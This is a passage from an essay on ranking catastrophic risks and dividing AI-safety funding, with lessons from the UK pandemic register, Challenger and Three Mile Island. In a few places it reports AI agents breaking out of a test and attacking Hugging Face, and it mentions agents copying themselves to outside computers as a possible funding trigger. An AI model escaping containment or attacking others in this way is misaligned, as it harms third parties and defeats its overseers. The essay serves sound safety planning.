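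Covid-19 killed more than 200,000 people in the UK, over 2,000 times the figure in the register.

The high ranking for influenza did lead to preparation. Public Health England's *Exercise Cygnus Report* (2017) describes a three-day national exercise in October 2016, when more than 950 people from government, the health service, local emergency groups and prisons rehearsed the peak of an influenza pandemic. But the first report of the UK's Covid-19 inquiry, *Module 1 report* (Hallett, 2024), concluded that the country had "prepared for the wrong pandemic". The government's only pandemic strategy dated from 2011, and officials virtually abandoned it when Covid-19 arrived. The UK lacked a test, trace and isolate system that it could expand quickly. Officials had not learned enough from earlier exercises and outbreaks, and groupthink often weakened the advice that ministers received.

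The probability estimate was the smallest of these problems, since experts expected a pandemic, the government ranked the risk first, and a pandemic occurred. The serious error was that the government's scenarios for infectious disease covered a huge influenza pandemic and a small outbreak of a new disease, but omitted a huge outbreak of a new disease. The Herald's *How well prepared was the UK to cope with a pandemic?* quotes the inquiry's finding that "too much reliance was placed on a single scenario".

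The UK also failed to act on the ranking, since much of what it lacked would have helped against influenza too. A contact-tracing system, for example, does not depend on which virus is spreading. Ranking influenza first had led the UK to write plans and run exercises, but not to build enough capacity to respond.

Hallett argues that the cost of the pandemic proves that spending on preparedness is vital. That is probably true of pandemics, which experts considered likely. But one disaster cannot show how much a government should have spent beforehand, or on which measures. The same argument would also support unlimited spending on any hazard after it had struck.

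The UK Covid-19 Inquiry recommended that the government stop relying on single worst-case scenarios and assess a wider range for each risk. The UK government says it has since strengthened the national assessment and brought in more outside challenge. In 2025 the UK Health Security Agency published the *Health Security Risk Assessment*, its first overall comparison of the health risks it has to consider. According to the UK government's guide, the pandemic scenario in the 2026 register involves an unknown pathogen. That corrects the error about influenza, but the register still scores reasonable worst-case scenarios.

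AI funders could easily make a similar mistake. If they picture loss of control as one very capable system escaping from a laboratory, they may pay for defences that would not work against hundreds of agents working together, as OpenAI's agents did in the Hugging Face attack.

### The Space Shuttle and the 1975 reactor study

After the Space Shuttle Challenger broke up in 1986, the physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the commission investigating the accident, asked people at NASA how likely a flight was to end in disaster. Working engineers said about 1 in 100, and managers said about 1 in 100,000. If the managers had been right, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for 274 years and expected to lose only one.

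NASA lost two shuttles in 135 flights, or about 1 in 68. If the risk had been 1 in 100,000 per flight, the chance of losing two or more would have been about one in a million. When the programme ended, NASA retrospectively estimated the risk at roughly 1 in 10 for the earliest flights and 1 in 90 for the last ones, so even the engineers had been too optimistic about the early years.

NASA managers' estimate of the risk of losing a shuttle was wrong by a factor of about 1,000, but NASA already knew about the problem that destroyed Challenger. Hot gas was eroding the rubber seals in the booster rockets, and one of those seals failed. On an earlier flight, the gas had eaten a third of the way through a seal. Managers described this as a safety factor of three, although the designers had never intended the seals to erode at all. The night before the launch, engineers at the company that made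 the boosters advised against flying in such cold weather, and managers overruled them, so a better estimate would have helped only if the managers had been willing to act on it.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's 1975 Reactor Safety Study used event trees and fault trees to calculate that a reactor core would melt about once in 20,000 years of operation. In 1978 a review group led by the physicist Harold Lewis judged that the methods were sound but that the study greatly understated its uncertainty. The group could not tell whether the probabilities were too high or too low, but it still recommended that regulators use the methods more.

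A reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted in March 1979. By then, American power reactors had run for a combined total of fewer than 1,000 years, so at the study's rate the chance of a meltdown by that date was below 5%. One accident is weak evidence, but it suggests that the estimate was too low.

The study did better at ranking accident scenarios. Regulators had concentrated on the sudden rupture of a large pipe, but the study found that small leaks and human error contributed more to the risk. At Three Mile Island, coolant escaped through a valve that had stuck open, and operators misread the situation and made it worse. The same kind of valve had stuck open 18 months earlier at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. That incident caused no serious damage, and its lesson did not reach the operators in Pennsylvania. Regulators therefore had a fairly good ranking and a warning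 from an earlier incident, but did not use either in time.

The order of the causes held up better than the total because the analysts had used one method for all of them and many errors affected each cause similarly. Rankings of AI hazards rarely have this advantage. The estimate for cyberattacks may come from a causal model and the one for loss of control from a survey, in which case their errors would have little in common.

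These records are not a fair sample, since people remember the estimates that failed. They show how rankings go wrong, but not how often.

### The case against steering by probabilities

The best-known sceptics, Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, argue in their 2024 essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that a forecaster can justify a probability with past cases, a reliable theory, or a record of good judgement. Forecasters of asteroid impacts have both past cases and a theory, because astronomers have counted thousands of small impacts and physics links an asteroid's size to the damage it does. Forecasters of AI catastrophes have neither, so they rely on judgement, and their judgements differ widely. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, a quarter of AI experts put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 at 12% or more,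 and another quarter put it at 0.25% or less.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that one cannot tell from past accuracy who is good at judging rare events. Suppose one forecaster always gives the true probability. Another does the same but never goes below 1%, so she exaggerates a one-in-a-million risk by a factor of 10,000. They calculate that it would take about a hundred million forecasts for the first forecaster to have a 95% chance of scoring better than the second.

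That number is so large partly because they assume that the two forecasters answer different questions, so luck on ordinary events hides the small difference in skill. If both answered the same questions, roughly 100,000 would be enough. If every question concerned an event with a true probability below 1%, about 1,000 would be enough, which is difficult but not absurd. The remaining objection, that skill on other questions might not carry over to AI catastrophes, is harder to answer.

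The blogger titotal argues in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain* that data on deaths caused by AI so far reflect today's systems, not the future ones people worry about.

Narayanan and Kapoor also object on political grounds. A government that restricts what people can do owes them an explanation, and an estimate of 10% from some experts is a weak one. They accept that forecasts may help companies and other private decision-makers. A philanthropic foundation can therefore rely on uncertain forecasts more easily than a ministry can, and a ministry can rely on them more easily to fund research than to justify a ban.

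The incidents of 2026 have weakened one of their arguments. In 2024 they wrote that there was little evidence that could change anyone's mind about existential risk from AI. Agents that break out of a test and attack another company are such evidence, although the probability of a catastrophe remains very uncertain.

In "Democratising Risk", a chapter of Beard and Hobson's anthology, Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp criticise the values behind the estimates. They argue that the most influential research on existential risk defines a catastrophe as the loss of humanity's future potential, and often measures that potential by how many happy people or digital minds could one day exist. Under an early version of this definition, a future in which humans lived fairly and sustainably for a billion years without major technological progress would count as an existential catastrophe, though few people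 would call it one.

The choice of values can reverse a ranking even when everyone accepts the same probabilities. Suppose hazard X has a 10% chance of killing 10 million people, and hazard Y has a 1-in-100,000 chance of killing all 8 billion. If a funder counts only people alive today, X ranks first, with a million expected deaths to Y's 80,000. Cremer and Kemp cite one low estimate that 10¹⁶ people could live in the future if humanity stays on Earth. If the funder also counts those lives as lost when humanity dies out, Y ranks first, with an expected loss of 100 billion lives, 100,000 times that of X.

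Cremer and Kemp also think that researchers favour speculative hazards. If assessors ask which single hazard could kill everyone, AI may rank above climate change because there are fewer data to contradict a story about how AI could do so. Cremer and Kemp would rather ask how much each hazard adds to the overall danger, including by weakening societies before another hazard strikes.

Spending recommendations can also contain hidden assumptions. According to Cremer and Kemp, Toby Ord ranked AI as the largest existential risk and recommended research on making advanced AI safe instead of delaying or stopping its development. That makes sense if nobody can stop the technology, which Cremer and Kemp dispute. They point out that a 1976 treaty against the hostile use of weather modification seems to have curtailed research on it.

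This criticism applies most strongly to rankings based on the far future. Under most moral views, an epidemic that kills a million people within ten years would be terrible, so a ranking by expected deaths over that period depends much less on philosophy. Such a ranking still needs a way to count lost political freedom, which has no obvious equivalent in deaths.

### What the defence can answer

Defenders of numerical estimates reply that every budget already implies them. Suppose a government turns down a $10 million programme that would cut the chance of a catastrophe by a tenth. The catastrophe would kill a million people, and the government values a life at $10 million. If *p* is the probability of the catastrophe, the programme's expected benefit is *p* × 0.1 × 1,000,000 × $10 million, or *p* × $1 trillion. This exceeds the cost if *p* is above 1 in 100,000. A government that accepts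 these figures but refuses the programme is acting as if the probability is lower than that, even if nobody has written down an estimate.

One suggestion is that governments should ignore the probabilities. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that suit a range of risk estimates and would help even if the risk were negligible. That is a reasonable test for cheap measures, but it rules out any measure that helps only if the risk is substantial. Aryeh Englander, replying on their newsletter, AI Snake Oil, observed that uncertainty can support either side of the argument. One could equally ask whether a policy would help if the risk were high.

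Another reply is that people can correct an estimate once it is public. *A case for nuanced risk assessment*, in which an employee of the forecasting site Metaculus responds to the essay, argues that stated probabilities let others track who is usually right. Critics could find the fault in the UK register because the Cabinet Office had published a figure, "up to 100 fatalities", that was specific enough to be proved wrong. But nobody corrected it before 2020, so publication helps only if somebody is responsible for finding errors and has the power to change the plan. Ord proposed a UK chief risk officer with that authority, along with risk units in departments and an independent institute to audit them, at a cost of about £8 million a year.

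Defenders also say that a budget may need only a rough estimate. Ord's own figures for existential catastrophe in the next century show when this is true:

| Hazard | Ord's estimate | Ratio of AI's estimate to this one |
|---|---|---|
| Unaligned AI | 1 in 10 | – |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 | 3 |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 | 100 |
| Asteroid or comet impact | 1 in 1,000,000 | 100,000 |

If each figure could be ten times too high or too low, the ratio between two of them could be wrong by a factor of 100. AI would still rank far above asteroids. In the extreme case it could be level with nuclear war, and we would not know whether it ranks above or below engineered pandemics.

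Estimates this rough can support a decision to spend substantial money on AI safety, but not a decision about how to divide it among hazards whose estimates differ by a factor of two or three, let alone by the half a percentage point that separated dangerous capabilities from weapons and cyberattacks in the Delphi study.

None of these replies answers the objection about values. A funder can use new evidence to correct a probability, but not to determine how much a future life or a lost democracy should count. Funders should be open about this by publishing the ranking under several sets of values and checking which spending decisions change. The replies also do little to answer the political objection, because an estimate that is better than nothing may still be too weak to justify a ban.

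A further problem, raised by a reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay, is that AI risk has no obvious "no action" case. Astronomers can estimate the risk from an asteroid with and without intervention because its path does not depend on human plans. But AI companies work on making their systems controllable anyway, because customers want products that do what they ask. Two forecasters who say 5% may therefore be assuming very different amounts of safety work. A funder should ask forecasters what they assume others will spend. Otherwise, the same precautions may be counted twice, once in the forecast and again as a benefit of the grant.

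### Choosing under different views of AI

Much of the disagreement about AI risk comes from different views of what kind of technology AI is. The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026), which draws on workshops attended by over 300 people, describes three common views. Some people think AI is a mirage, with limits that its promoters hide. Others, including Narayanan and Kapoor, think it is a normal technology like electricity, which will change society gradually as institutions adapt. A third group expects AI to become an autonomous power, far more capable than people and possibly beyond human control.

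Each view would lead to a different budget. Someone who sees AI as a mirage would spend on preventing fraud and the careless use of unreliable systems. Someone who sees it as a normal technology would spend on protecting institutions from misuse and accidents. Someone who expects AI to have autonomous power would spend much more on keeping AI systems under control.

The Federation of American Scientists recommends measures that people could support for different reasons, such as better testing, more openness about what models can do, and government staff who can judge developers' claims independently. It also gives policymakers five questions to ask about any proposal, including what evidence would change the proposer's mind and whether that evidence is likely to arrive in time to act.

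The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter limits on advanced AI, paid for the work, though the Federation says the views are its own. The Federation mostly leaves the mirage view out of its analysis, so it tests its recommendations mainly against the two views in which AI is a serious danger. It also multiplies threat, vulnerability and consequence, the formula that the National Research Council rejected for terrorism. The Federation calls the formula a heuristic and does not use it to calculate a budget.

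Robust decision making, a method developed at RAND, turns this way of thinking into a procedure. Analysts list the options and calculate how each would perform in many possible futures, without first agreeing on how likely those futures are. They look for the conditions in which a promising option fails, change the option to protect against them, and test it again. They aim for an option that does acceptably well across the plausible futures, even if it is not the best in any of them.

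One common measure is regret, the difference between what an option achieves in a given future and what the best option would have achieved there. In this invented example, a funder has one budget and three ways to spend it. The middle columns give the units of loss avoided under each view of AI:

| Option | Mirage | Normal technology | Autonomous power | Largest regret | Expected loss avoided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
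| Research on control | 0 | 10 | 120 | 50 | 64 |
| Defences against misuse | 10 | 60 | 30 | 90 | 40 |
| Half on each | 5 | 40 | 80 | 40 | 56.5 |

The last column assumes that the funder gives the three views probabilities of 10%, 40% and 50%. Research on control then has the highest expected value, but if AI turns out to be a normal technology, it avoids 50 fewer units of loss than defences against misuse would. Splitting the money never falls more than 40 units short of the best option, and it is the only choice that achieves at least half of the best possible result under every view. However, its expected loss avoided is 7.5 units, or about 12%, lower than that of research on control.

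The table also shows how precise the probabilities need to be. If the chance of a mirage stays at 10%, research on control has the highest expected value when autonomous power is more than about 39% likely. Defences against misuse are best when it is less than about 26% likely, and the split is best in between. A funder who is sure this probability is above 50% does not need to know whether it is 60% or 80%, but one who thinks it could be anywhere from 20% to 60% has a good reason to split the money.

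This method still requires somebody to estimate tractability to fill in the middle columns, and those estimates may be as doubtful as the probabilities. The result can also depend on one extreme entry. If research on control would avoid 200 units under autonomous power instead of 120, the split's largest regret would rise to 120, and a funder trying to minimise regret would put everything into control. The method cannot protect against a future that nobody has listed, just as planning for ten variations on an influenza pandemic would not have prepared the UK for Covid-19.

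### Funding floors, shared capabilities and staged grants

A simpler protection is to guarantee every major hazard a minimum amount. In the earlier example, a funder with $60 million and three hazards thinks the largest, hazard A, is so hard to reduce that it should get only $0.5 million. If the funder is right, giving each hazard at least $10 million lowers the total loss avoided only slightly, from 47.6 units to 47.2. If hazard A is instead as easy to reduce as the most hopeful estimate in that example (a *k* of 50 instead of 400), the minimum raises the total from 48.5 to 63. The minimum therefore increases the expected loss avoided if the funder sees more than about a 3% chance of being wrong in that way.

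Funding floors suit hazards such as extreme concentration of power, which rank high in surveys but have few tests, experts or established programmes. A modest guaranteed sum could pay people to find out whether anything useful can be done. But the list of guaranteed recipients may grow. In the American homeland security grants, small minimums for 50 states used up more than a third of the money. A funder can afford floors for four or five hazards, but covering all 24 risks from the Delphi study would leave little to allocate by merit.

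Spending on measures that work against many hazards also reduces the need for an accurate ranking. Suppose one measure would cut the expected loss from every AI hazard by 2%, and another at the same price would cut the loss from cyberattacks alone by 5%. The narrow measure is better only if cyberattacks account for more than 40% of the total expected loss. The funder has to judge whether that share is above 40%, but doesn't need to rank the other hazards.

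Few measures help equally against every risk. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Global Risk*, a briefing book for policymakers, recommends spending on incident reporting, crisis response and backup systems, because even well-governed systems will fail. These measures would help after a cyberattack or a failure to control an AI system. They would help much less against a government that used AI to escape democratic checks, since that government might be running the crisis response.

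Funders can also release money in stages. The Federation of American Scientists proposes that governments track a few indicators, including how long AI systems can work on their own and how much AI research is done by AI, and tie them to decisions in advance. A funder could do the same with precursors, for example by promising more money for control research if an independent body confirms that AI agents have copied themselves to outside computers.

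Suppose there is a 30% chance that a hazard is serious. Spending $100 million now would avoid 100 units of loss if it is serious and nothing if it is not, or 30 units on average. The funder could instead spend $20 million now and the other $80 million only after a warning. Suppose the warning always comes when the hazard is serious, and only then, but the later money is less effective, so this plan avoids 70 units instead of 100. The staged plan then avoids 21 units on average and costs $44 million on average. It avoids less loss in total but about 60% more per dollar, and the savings can go to other hazards.

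The plan works only if the warning comes in time and the funder responds to it. NASA's managers saw the damaged seals and took them as evidence of safety. OpenAI's staff had an alert two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face but let their test continue. A funder should therefore write down the trigger in advance, name someone outside the programme to judge whether it has happened, and set the money aside so that nobody has to argue for it again. Ord's paper notes that preparation tends to increase after a disaster and then fade, and that protected budgets can help.

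Some capacity also takes years to build. If training enough specialists takes three years and a catastrophe could follow the first clear warning within one year, the funder has to pay for the training before any warning arrives. This may be true of work on a sudden loss of control. With a gradual concentration of power, there may be no single event to trigger funding, so the money would have to come from a funding floor or a regular review.
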